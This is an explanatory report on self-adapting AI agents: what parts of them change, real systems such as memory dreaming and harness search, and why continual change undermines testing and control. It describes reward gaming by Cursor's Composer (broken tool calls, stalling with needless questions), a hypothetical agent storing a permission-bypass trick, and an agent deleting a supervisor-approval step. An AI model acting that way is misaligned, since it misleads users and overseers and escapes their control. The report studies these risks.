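# Self-adapting AI agents: continual change, stability and control

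## What is a self-adapting agentic system, and which parts of it can change?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions towards a goal over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent can look something up, act on what it finds, read the result and carry on. Many agents keep the configuration their developers gave them, but a self-adapting agent's experience changes stored parts of the system that shape its later behaviour. Researchers also use the terms "self-evolving" and "self-improving" agents, which have slightly different definitions.

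Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that reads messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and passes difficult cases to a supervisor. After each case, the agent writes a short note on what worked, and before a similar case it reads the relevant notes. The notes file starts empty. Six months later it holds several thousand entries, which no employee has read in full, and the agent handles a complaint about a late parcel quite differently, although nobody has retrained the model or edited the code.

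### Four parts that can change

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, divide an agent into a foundation model and a harness. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: instructions, tools, memory, control flow and checks. For the study of change a finer division helps. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent at step $t$ as

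$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights, $M$ for memory and context, $T$ for tools and skills, and $W$ for workflow. The same lesson about late parcels could end up in any of the four.

| Part | What it holds | A change in the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's responses | The system trains the model further on transcripts of its own successful cases |
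| Memory and context | Text the model reads: notes, instructions, worked examples, customer profiles | A new note advises offering a refund before the customer asks |
| Tools and skills | Programs the agent can call | The agent writes a function that checks the courier's status and issues the refund in one call |
| Workflow or harness code | The order of steps, the routing of cases, the checks | The agent removes the step that sends large refunds to the supervisor |

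*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the parts of an agent by the form of the stored object. Memory is text that influences the model when the model reads it, while a tool is code that extends what the agent can do. Written instructions for handling refunds therefore belong to memory, and a program that runs the same steps in a set order belongs to workflow. The difference matters because the model can ignore written instructions but cannot skip a step that the surrounding program runs.

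Where a change is stored also affects how easily people can undo it. Anyone with access can find a bad note and delete it. Lin and colleagues treat such text changes as reversible, whereas nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights. Operators can still do an ordinary rollback by restoring an earlier saved version of the system, but restoring old weights discards everything the model has learned since, both good and bad.

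### The adaptation cycle

Adaptation runs as a cycle. The agent acts: it handles a case and leaves a record. It receives feedback, perhaps a customer's rating or the news that the customer has complained again. From the record and the feedback it proposes candidate changes, which are modifications that have not yet become permanent. It selects one of them, or none. Finally it commits the selected change to its stored state, and the next case meets a slightly different agent. In a simplified version of the notation of Chen and colleagues,

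$$A_{t+1} = U(A_t, \delta_t), \qquad \delta_t \in \Delta_t = P(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the record of what the agent did and $f_t$ is the feedback. The mechanism $P$ turns them into a set of candidate changes $\Delta_t$, which includes changing nothing. The operation $U$ writes the selected candidate, $\delta_t$, into the system.

In a simple note-taking agent, proposal, selection and commitment happen in one step, because a note takes effect as soon as the model writes it. Keeping them separate matters when feedback favours a change that may not be allowed. Suppose the agent refunds a customer without checking whether the parcel has arrived, and the customer gives five stars. The feedback supports a note recommending immediate refunds, but it doesn't show that the shop permits skipping the check. Chen and colleagues state the principle as "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion",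 and accordingly give each candidate both an estimate of its usefulness and a separate condition representing the safety and authorisation evidence the system needs before it commits.

A gate is a check that decides whether to keep a candidate change, so it must run after the change is proposed and before it is committed. A change that passes has met only the requirements that designers built into the gate at that step, and those may omit something that matters to the organization using the system.

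Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use the same separation to explain how a small failure grows. They imagine two coding agents that find the same trick for getting round a permission. One produces an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other stores the trick as a reusable skill, gets a high score with it and applies it in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn it too. The initial failure is identical, so the difference must come from selection and storage. The term misevolution covers such cases, in which self-adaptation leads to unintended or harmful behaviour without an attack.

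### Neighbouring cases

An agent's behaviour can change without self-adaptation. If the company that supplies the underlying model releases a new version, the shop's agent may behave differently overnight, perhaps more so than after months of notes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of change by who runs the process. In conventional development, engineers curate the data and schedule the updates, while a self-evolving agent learns from its own interactions. A vendor's update is therefore not self-adaptation, because the agent's experience with the shop's customers did not cause it.

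An agent can also stay the same while the world around it changes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that faces new products and updated company policies. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the agent, it will keep telling customers they have 30. The risk of such outdated answers is the main practical argument for letting agents adapt. A correction made within a single conversation does not count as adaptation if nothing from it persists after the conversation ends.

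Researchers disagree about how strictly to define a self-adapting agentic system. Lin and colleagues require that some signal of success direct the changes, that the changes persist across sessions, and that the agent make them without human approval of each step. That excludes a memory that stores every interaction indiscriminately, as well as any system in which a person approves each update. Gao and colleagues set no rigid threshold and allow for a range from early, partial forms to full autonomy. The broader definition is more useful for questions of stability and control. An agent's experience can still change it when a supervisor approves every note, but the strict definition would exclude the system as soon as someone added that approval step.

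Recursive self-improvement is a narrower and more ambitious idea. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that an ultraintelligent machine could design ever better machines, and to later work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who emphasized a growing capacity to improve, beyond better performance at tasks. Liu and colleagues use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. An agent that accumulates notes on refunds may have a fixed improver, but if it rewrites its instructions for turning cases into notes, and later notes follow the new instructions, it has revised the improver. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a retained change alters how the system produces the next improvement.

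An agent that revises its note-writing instructions might make them worse. For this reason, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, grades evidence on four levels: adaptation within one task, a lasting gain in capability, a revised process that later learning inherits, and a verified gain in the improver itself. The top level is hard to reach. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later changes, but studies have not established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Even without any such improvement, ordinary note-taking can move an agent far from its original behaviour.

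### Two ancestors: the homeostat and autonomic computing

Machines that alter themselves until they work are much older than language models. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) described one called the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sent the other three a current that grew with its own magnet's distance from the centre. The strength and direction of these connections determined whether the magnets came to rest or kept moving away from the centre. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees off centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved that unit to a new setting. Each switch had 25 positions, whose values came from a table of random numbers, so the four switches had 390,625 possible combinations. The machine kept stepping until it reached a combination that brought the magnets back to the centre, where the relays stayed open.

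Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It rejects settings that drive it to a critical limit and keeps the rest. He compared it with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it amplifies every roll and keeps doing so. An ultrastable pilot would make the same mistake at first, but the growing roll would make it change its settings until one levelled the plane.

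The homeostat could change only its connections. The 45-degree limit, the set of available settings and the rule that crossing the limit triggers a change of setting were all fixed. It also had no gate to check new settings, so each one took effect immediately, and only the movement of the magnets showed whether it was any good.

IBM took up self-adjustment half a century later because its software had grown to tens of millions of lines and needed skilled staff to install, configure and tune it. In March 2001 Paul Horn, the company's head of research, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out an architecture for it. An autonomic manager controls a managed element, such as a database or a printer, by repeating four steps. It monitors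 the element and its surroundings, analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes the plan. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge.

The article sketched a research programme more than a finished product, but it specified that such a system might change its configuration, tuning parameters and component versions. In one example, an accounting system installs five new modules, and minutes later automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system returns to its old version, works out which module is to blame and sends a report to a developer. Here the system checks the change after installing it, which is tolerable because it can roll back.

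In Kephart and Chess's proposal, people would keep control of the goals and constraints. They warned that a system with so much leverage would magnify any mistake in the goals. They also separated the manager from the element it managed, though they expected that this separation might one day "melt away". In language-model agents it can disappear altogether, since one model may answer the customer, write the note about the case and judge whether the note is worth keeping. Lin and colleagues point out that the state an agent updates can include parts of its update mechanism.

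### Stability and control

The word "stability" has meant several things in these literatures, and a system can have one kind without the others.

*Dynamic stability*, in the sense used by engineers and by Ashby, means that a system settles after a disturbance instead of oscillating or diverging. If a courier strike brings the shop a week of angry messages, a dynamically stable agent adjusts its refunds and levels off. An unstable one swings from refunding everybody to refunding nobody, because each batch of complaints prompts a note that overcorrects the previous one. Ashby had to restrict the homeostat's switches to one step every two or three seconds, because switching too quickly can discard a good setting before its effects show, while switching too slowly lets a bad one do damage. The time a system stays in one configuration before switching is its dwell time. Ashby also warned that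 a system with badly placed limits may seek an inappropriate goal, so an agent may settle into undesirable behavior.

*Retention* means that the system keeps the abilities it had before it adapted. Research on lifelong learning often calls this "stability" and, as Gao and colleagues explain, tries to balance it with plasticity, the capacity to acquire new knowledge. The homeostat was dynamically stable but retained almost nothing. After adapting to one environment and then another, it usually had to start afresh when it returned to the first. Ashby showed why blind search will not find a single setting that suits every environment. Suppose a setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting each environment, independently of the others. If the search takes one second for one environment, it takes about a minute and a half for three and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

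*Preservation of limits* means that refusals, permissions and safety behaviour survive adaptation. It needs its own name because it can fail while everything else is preserved. Gong and colleagues note that a loss of capability does not necessarily imply a loss of safety. The converse matters at least as much. The customer-service agent might keep all its skills but stop asking the supervisor about large refunds. Both are regressions, meaning losses of something the system could do, or of a limit it respected, before a change. Fang and colleagues propose a strict order of priority in which an agent must first maintain safety and stability during any modification, then preserve its performance, and only then evolve. This is a sensible design principle, but it groups safety with stability, and a test of one may reveal nothing about the other.

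The people responsible for a system have *control* to the extent that they can predict, limit, stop and reverse both what it does and how it changes. They may control its actions without controlling its changes. For example, a supervisor can prevent a wrongful refund by interrupting a conversation, but the agent will start the next one with the note that recommended the refund still in its file. An agent can also be stable without being under control, since it may behave well for months while nobody has any way to reverse its changes if its behavior gets worse. An agent that oscillates badly is still partly under control if the staff can freeze its notes and restore last month's copy.

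## How do agents change their own operation in practice?

There are now working systems that change each of the four parts of an agent. They differ in what triggers a change, what the system writes and where, when the change takes effect, and who can see it.

### Memory: Anthropic's dreaming

Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the service stores memories as files, which an agent reads and writes with the same commands it uses for the rest of its work. A log records which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can restore an earlier version, remove an entry from the history, or give agents different access rights. For example, they can make a company-wide store read-only while keeping each user's own store writable.

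Anthropic's *Dreams*, a page of developer documentation, warns that a store accumulates duplicates, contradictions and stale entries as agents add notes one at a time over many sessions. If the online shop shortens its return period, for example, the store may hold both the old limit and the new one. In May 2026 Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled job that cleans up the store and looks for patterns that a single agent can't see, such as a mistake that recurs across sessions.

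A dream is a job that takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The developer picks the model and can add instructions, such as a request to focus on coding style. The job copies the store and edits only the copy, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries with the latest value and adding new insights. This usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours, and Anthropic charges its standard rates for the text the model processes.

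The new memories take effect when future sessions use the new store. Anthropic lets developers choose whether dreaming updates memory automatically or a person reviews the changes first. A reviewer can watch the job as it runs, read its transcript afterwards, and delete the new store if it looks wrong. This review can block a bad update, but it is demanding for a store with thousands of entries because the job reorganises all of it at once.

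The best-known result comes from Harvey, a legal software company. With dreaming, its agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools, and completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. Since a completion rate cannot exceed 100%, the starting rate must have been about 17% or lower, so the rise could have been from 5% to 30% or from 16% to 96%. Anthropic does not report either rate, the number of tasks, or whether the earlier agents had no memory at all or memory without dreaming. If a few awkward file types were blocking most of the work, one handwritten instruction might have helped as much. The agents may also have dropped some checks in order to finish more often, which a completion rate does not measure. Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors with the basic memory feature, but most of the same questions remain open.

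### Skills and instructions: Warp's loop

A skill is a file of instructions that an agent looks up when it needs them for a task. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes how the software company Warp lets these files change. Warp's engineers had complained that their code-review agent made unhelpful comments. They could correct the agent, but it lost the corrections when the session ended.

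Warp now uses two skills. The base skill contains the instructions for the job. The improver skill guides a second agent that runs on a schedule. This agent compares the first agent's suggestions with people's responses and proposes a small edit to the base skill.

Segner follows one such edit. In Warp's open-source project, an agent reads each new problem report and assigns labels. It left one report without the label "ready to spec", which means that contributors can start writing specifications. A maintainer commented on the report, saying which label he had expected and why. Later the scheduled agent ran a script that collected recent reports with feedback, and it proposed a new instruction to apply the label when a report describes a real problem, even if the interface design is still open. It submitted the edit as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others can review,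 and explained the feedback behind it. Once a person reviews and merges such an edit, the next run uses the new instructions.

One comment on a report thus changes how the agent treats every later report of that kind. This makes the loop efficient, but it also means that a mistaken comment can affect many reports. Warp advises teams to assume that some feedback will be wrong, limit whose comments count, and have a person either filter the feedback or do the final review. The company also separates skills, which people change deliberately, from memory, which the agent writes itself and changes continually. Segner does not report how much the labelling or the reviews improved, so the article is better evidence for the procedure than for its benefit.

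Other agents write their own skills without waiting for a scheduled improver. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, an open-source system, creates skills from experience and improves them during use. According to CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, the agent can write a skill after completing a complex task, and a component called the Curator tracks which skills the agent uses, archives stale ones and suggests which to combine.

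### Harness code: searching for a better program

Much of a harness is program code, so an agent that writes software can rewrite it. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Language-model agents cannot in practice produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

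The system started with a single coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, it chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code, producing a new agent. The new agent attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, and then 50 more if it could still edit code. Agents that kept this ability entered the archive even when they scored worse than their parents.

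The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first. The underlying model stayed the same, so the gain came from the code around it. For example, the agents learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Keeping weak agents also helped, since two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder. Part of the improvement process stayed fixed, because the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

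One run took about two weeks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a comparable run with newer models would cost about $13,000, mostly for running the benchmark. Successors have refined the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, chooses parents based on the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Scores have also risen, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later systems at 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task selection from SWE-bench. Those systems used other models, so the scores do not show how much the search itself improved.

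*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate coding agent, Claude Code, to rewrite the harness of an agent whose model stays fixed. For every harness tried so far, a folder holds the source code, the scores and a full record of each run. The coding agent searches these folders, works out why earlier versions failed and writes new ones. The system tests them, saves the results and repeats, typically trying about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds in a few hours. The full records greatly improved results in a text-classification experiment. The median harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the coding agent had full records, 34.6% when it had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had code, scores and summaries.

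On held-out classification examples, the selected harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness, and it used less than a quarter as much text. In mathematics, a harness that looks up solved problems raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level questions by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which the search had never used. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the harness reached 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-designed harness that was one of the search's two starting points. Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, so this result is the weakest evidence of a generally better harness.

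*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE; Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of what each change was supposed to achieve. The experiment began with a harness that could only run commands, and used GPT-5.4 for all three agents. One agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second reads the records of these attempts and reports why they failed or succeeded. A third edits the harness, which consists of seven kinds of component in separate files. For each edit, this agent lists the evidence behind it, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. In the next round, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverses edits that did not work. The editing agent can write only inside the harness folder, and cannot change the program that checks the answers or swap the model for a stronger one.

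The success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, which took roughly 32 hours. This was a gain of six or seven tasks in a single run of the search. To find the source of the gain, Lin, Liu and colleagues put each evolved part into the original harness on its own. The new memory raised the score to 75.3%, the new tools to 73.0%, and the new middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) to 71.9%. The new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads at the start, lowered it to 67.4%. The memory and the prompt are both text, so being text does not explain the drop. The memory contained 12 lessons about specific situations, whereas the prompt contained 79 lines of general discipline. The agent also predicted 51% of the tasks that its edits fixed, but only 11% of those they broke.

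An independent check casts doubt on how far such gains reach. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran AHE's procedure with three models on a corrected version of the benchmark and compared it with a much simpler method: attempting each task five times and choosing one result. Without access to the test programs, the evolved harness averaged 67.4%, the original harness 68.2%, and repeated attempts 72.3%. They then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select the best and measured it on the remaining 34. It averaged 63.2%, the same as the original harness.

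The check used five rounds and one attempt per task, and switched off a component that collects material from outside sources, so it was not a full rerun. Lin, Liu and colleagues' own results also give some evidence that the changes carry over. Their finished harness raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, though on the tasks it had evolved on. On SWE-bench, which the search had not used, it scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the original, while processing 12% less text. These results suggest that, on familiar coding tasks, the search mostly fits the harness to the tasks it practises on.

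Results differ in unfamiliar environments. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules the player must discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could rewrite its memory as it played, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and skills. The agents adapted to each game separately, and each game gave detailed feedback. A customer-service agent that sees only an occasional star rating has much less to learn from.

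### Weights: from SEAL to live retraining

Most self-adapting agents do not change the model's weights. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives two reasons: retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and training it on a few recent interactions can erode its general abilities. Systems that do change the weights therefore need a way to turn a small amount of experience into good training data.

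In SEAL, the method introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own training material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion weights a short passage and asked it to list the passage's implications, a list they call a "self-edit". The system trained the model on the passage and the list, adjusting only a small add-on to the weights, and then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. An outer loop rewarded self-edits that led to better answers and trained the model to write more like them.

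The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without any training on the passage. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, but adding the model's own list, which rewrote the passage's information, raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the score was 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% the model reached with lists from the much stronger GPT-4.1. However, every passage in the experiment came with a ready-made set of questions, which a working agent would not have, and performance on earlier passages declined as the edits accumulated.

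People had written the template for SEAL's lists. In a follow-up by Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a newer model also designed the template and some of the training settings. Its best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human template, and its designs soon became very similar. The model could learn to produce useful training material but was less good at deciding what kind to produce.

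Later work in 2026 moved from passages to agents at work. These agents usually get one attempt at each task, unlike in ordinary training, and *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) bases its tests on this difference. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a service that collects an agent's live sessions, stores them for reuse and trains the model while the agent keeps working. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model that also edits its own harness.

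*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (November 2026) describes an agent that works in a household environment and edits its own weights directly between tasks, without conventional training. It compares each changed version with the unchanged one on practice tasks and keeps only the changes that hold up. Of the four model sizes, only the one with 27 billion weights sustained its improvement through several rounds. Because the agent tests its own changes, the check can be no better than the practice tasks.

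Cursor, which makes a programming tool with an agent called Composer, already updates the agent's weights from live use. It turns users' interactions into a training signal and can produce a new version of the model every five hours. Cursor described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, according to daily.dev's summary. The model also learned to collect reward without doing better work. It issued broken tool commands, which avoided a penalty, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

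Composer's updates are self-adaptation in the broad sense because the agent's experience causes them. A customer may not notice how they differ from ordinary vendor updates, since the experience comes from all users' sessions and the customer's copy behaves differently the next day.

### Speed, cost, legibility and reversibility

| What changes | Speed | Cost | Legibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
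| Memory | Minutes to a few hours for a dream | Standard charges for the text processed | Plain text, with a log of where each entry came from; slow to read in bulk | Restore an earlier version, or delete the dream's output |
| Skills | At Warp, the next scheduled run plus human review; in Hermes, during use | At Warp, one agent run and a reviewer's time | At Warp, a short edit with a written reason | Restore the earlier file |
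| Harness code | A few hours for Meta-Harness, about 32 hours for AHE, two weeks for the Darwin Gödel Machine | About $13,000 for a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's | Programmers can read the code, but its side effects are hard to foresee | Restore single files or the whole program |
| Weights | 30 to 45 seconds to try one self-edit in SEAL; a new version every five hours at Cursor | Training hardware and a system for collecting data | Nobody can read the change directly; people must test the behaviour | Load an earlier version and lose everything learned since |

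The differences in speed come mostly from testing rather than from writing the change. An agent can edit a file in seconds, and SEAL trains and tests a small model in under a minute. AHE needs more than a day because it runs 89 tasks at least twice in every round. Testing is also the main expense in *Group-Evolving Agents*, and Lee and colleagues call it the main bottleneck in their experiments. A developer can therefore make almost any of these systems faster and cheaper by testing less.

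How easily people can read a change depends more closely on the kind of object changed. Lee and colleagues point out that a reader can spot memorised answers in a harness because they appear as hard-coded rules, whereas memorised answers in a model's weights stay hidden. But even a readable note can have an effect its reader doesn't expect. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that stored experience saved agents from repeating old explorations, but could also encourage them to skip checks that the current task needed.

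### Commercial use and research

Changes to text are the most widely used in practice. Anthropic offers memory as a public beta and dreaming as a research preview that developers must request access to. Warp runs its loop across its open-source project, with thousands of code reviews, and anyone can install Hermes. Cursor shows that frequent weight updates are also commercially possible, at least for a company that controls the model, the product and the flow of user data. SEAL and its successors are still research projects.

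Automatic search over harness code has been tested in research settings. Lin, Liu and colleagues describe AHE as a controlled research prototype, and Zhang and colleagues kept their agents in isolated environments and did not deploy them. These searches depend on tasks that an agent can repeat many times and that a program can mark right or wrong. A shop cannot have the same customer repeat a complaint for every version of its agent, so systems that learn from real work mostly rely on comments, ratings and what users do next.

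## Why does change become continual, and which engineering assumptions does that break?

Users keep producing comments, ratings and corrections, so an agent that learns from this feedback always has new material. It also has reason to adapt because its surroundings change, its parts depend on one another, and its behaviour affects what it learns next.

### Four causes of continual change

Every session with a self-adapting agent yields material for an update, whereas a conventional program can process a million orders without giving anyone a reason to edit it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each training cycle at Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) from sessions with the current version. Training on these sessions quickly also helps, because training works best on data that the current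 version produced. Older data makes the model more likely to overdo a habit that has stopped helping. Each new version therefore makes old sessions less useful and creates a need for new ones.

The tasks, tools and underlying models also change. In *Sports Agent*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) report figures from an Alibaba product that answers sports questions. About 63% of questions needed the database of games and statistics during the playoffs. The share fell to 43% in the offseason, when users asked more about trades and the draft. Over six months, the product gained three data sources, and more than 100 data fields changed. The original agent, which engineers only occasionally repaired by hand, fell from 88% to 75% in weekly factual accuracy over eight weeks. Some of that drop may reflect harder questions, since a database can confirm a score more easily than a trade rumour, but users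 got worse answers either way. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes similar changes in interfaces, permissions and tools for agents that operate ordinary software through its screens.

A change in one part of an agent can make another part out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do alone. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could handle at once, so engineers made the harness reset that text. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, and the resets became "just overhead", as Anthropic put it in *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

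The classic account of such dependence is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. They called it entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model makes predictions from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If the typical values of $x_1$ change, the model may come to use the other $n-1$ inputs differently, and adding or removing an input can have the same effect. The principle also applies to changes in training settings and data selection.

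Correcting an input without warning can make a model perform worse if the input has been wrong for a long time, because the model has probably adjusted to the error. If the courier's tracking feed always reported deliveries a day late, the online shop's customer-service agent would learn to ask customers to wait one more day. Once the courier fixed the feed, that advice would only delay refunds for lost parcels, and the agent would have to adapt again.

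Finally, the agent's changed behaviour affects the experience it learns from next. Sculley and colleagues use the term "direct feedback loop" for a model that influences the selection of its own future training data. Composer's habit of asking questions to put off edits grew in such a loop. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so each postponed edit removed a chance for training to correct Composer. Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Similarly, a shop agent that immediately refunds every late parcel never finds out how many would have arrived the next morning, so its notes contain no evidence against the habit. Whether such a loop stabilises or keeps amplifying the change depends on how strongly each round of experience changes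 the next.

Two systems can also influence each other through their effects on the world, which Sculley and colleagues call a hidden feedback loop. If one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving either one changes what users click on and therefore what the other learns. Two adapting agents in one company could keep each other changing this way even if neither can access the other's memory.

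### Lehman's law of continuing change

Software engineers faced a slower form of this problem half a century ago. Meir Lehman studied IBM's programming process in 1968 and then the growth of its OS/360 operating system. In the mid-1970s he formulated the first of his laws of software evolution. He wrote in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) that a program in real use "must be continually adapted else it becomes progressively less satisfactory".

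The law applies to programs that do a job in the world. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, contrast these with programs that only have to satisfy a formal specification, where correctness is a mathematical question. A customer-service agent has no such specification. Lehman reasoned that a finite program must contain assumptions about an unbounded world, and that some of them become false as the world changes. Using the program speeds this up. For instance, once customers learn that the shop's agent refunds quickly, more of them will ask for refunds, and the agent will face a different mix of cases from the one its designers expected.

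Lehman had studied only about five systems, with some twenty data points in the best case, and he admitted that he chose the word "law" partly by intuition. Lehman and Ramil later found data from other industrial systems broadly consistent with six of the eight laws, including continuing change. Critics objected that the laws merely describe how designers, managers and users behave. Lehman answered that software engineers have to accept such organisational forces as given.

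That objection matters more when software adapts itself. The law of continuing change should hold for agents too, because it depends mainly on a changing world, but Lehman's fifth law, "conservation of familiarity", depends on people. He observed that successive releases of a program tend to contain similar amounts of new material, and attributed this to the time everyone involved needs to master the changes. A self-adapting agent can commit its next change whether or not anyone has understood the last one, so the system can differ more and more from what its operators know about it.

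Lehman also held that a program grows more complex unless someone works to simplify it. Chen, Lin and colleagues saw the same tendency in their agent, where accumulating prompts, rules and skills could fit the system too closely to individual cases. Scheduled memory clean-ups, such as Anthropic's dreaming, also automate part of this simplification.

### Six assumptions that no longer hold

One assumption is that the tested version is the version in use, which lets a team test a system once and rely on the result until the next release. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a literature review, names this as the basic assumption that self-evolving agents challenge. A developer can test the shop's agent with an empty memory, but the agent leaves that state when it writes its first note. If two shops install the same agent on the same day, they will have different systems a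 month later because each agent has collected its own notes. A test in one shop is therefore weak evidence about the other.

*Changes are discrete and have an author.* When a programmer changes a refund rule, colleagues can read the edit and ask her why she made it and what she assumed. Her assumptions matter because they become part of the program even if nobody records them, as Lehman and Ramil point out. At Warp, a person reviews and merges each edit to a skill, so the change still has something close to an author. But an update to Composer's weights draws on so many sessions that nobody can explain why the model now behaves as it does. It can also be unclear when a change takes place. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of safety in self-evolving agents, distinguish storing an item from activating it. A note may go unused for months and begin to affect decisions only when a new kind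 of case leads the agent to retrieve it.

Continual change breaks the assumption that a version stays in use for longer than it takes to evaluate. If a version stays in use for a year, a month of testing is reasonable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent two weeks evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to miclchen's compilation *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Cursor's five-hour release cycle leaves no time for such an evaluation.

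Suppose an agent commits one update a day and an evaluation takes two weeks. The evaluators copy version 1, and by the time they report their findings, version 15 is in use. If the agent updated every five hours, the version they tested would be about 67 versions behind. The operator could freeze the agent until the evaluation ends, but a frozen agent can lose accuracy. Alibaba's original sports agent lost an average of 1.6 percentage points of accuracy a week, which would come to about three points over a two-week freeze.

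Evaluators can try to assess the risk from versions that do not exist yet. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models over the following six months carried low risk if existing trends held. It could make this forecast because it had several years of data on the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It warned that a breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend. To make a similar forecast for an adapting agent, an operator would need a record of how the agent's past changes had affected its behaviour. Even then, a single bad note could make the agent's behaviour depart from the trend.

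*Parts can be checked separately.* Engineers divide large systems into components with clear boundaries so that they can test a new component without retesting everything else. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning erodes these boundaries. For example, when a system combines several models, improving one can make the whole system less accurate if that model's remaining errors coincide more often with the others' errors.

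When agents write their own skills, skills that pass their tests one at a time can still combine into behaviour that nobody has observed. Suppose one skill reopens an order when a parcel comes back, and another refunds any order that has been open for a week. Each works as intended, but together they can refund a customer twice. With 100 skills there are 4,950 possible pairs, and each further skill adds at least 100 more. Forgotten code can also cause failures. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code in its system behaved unexpectedly.

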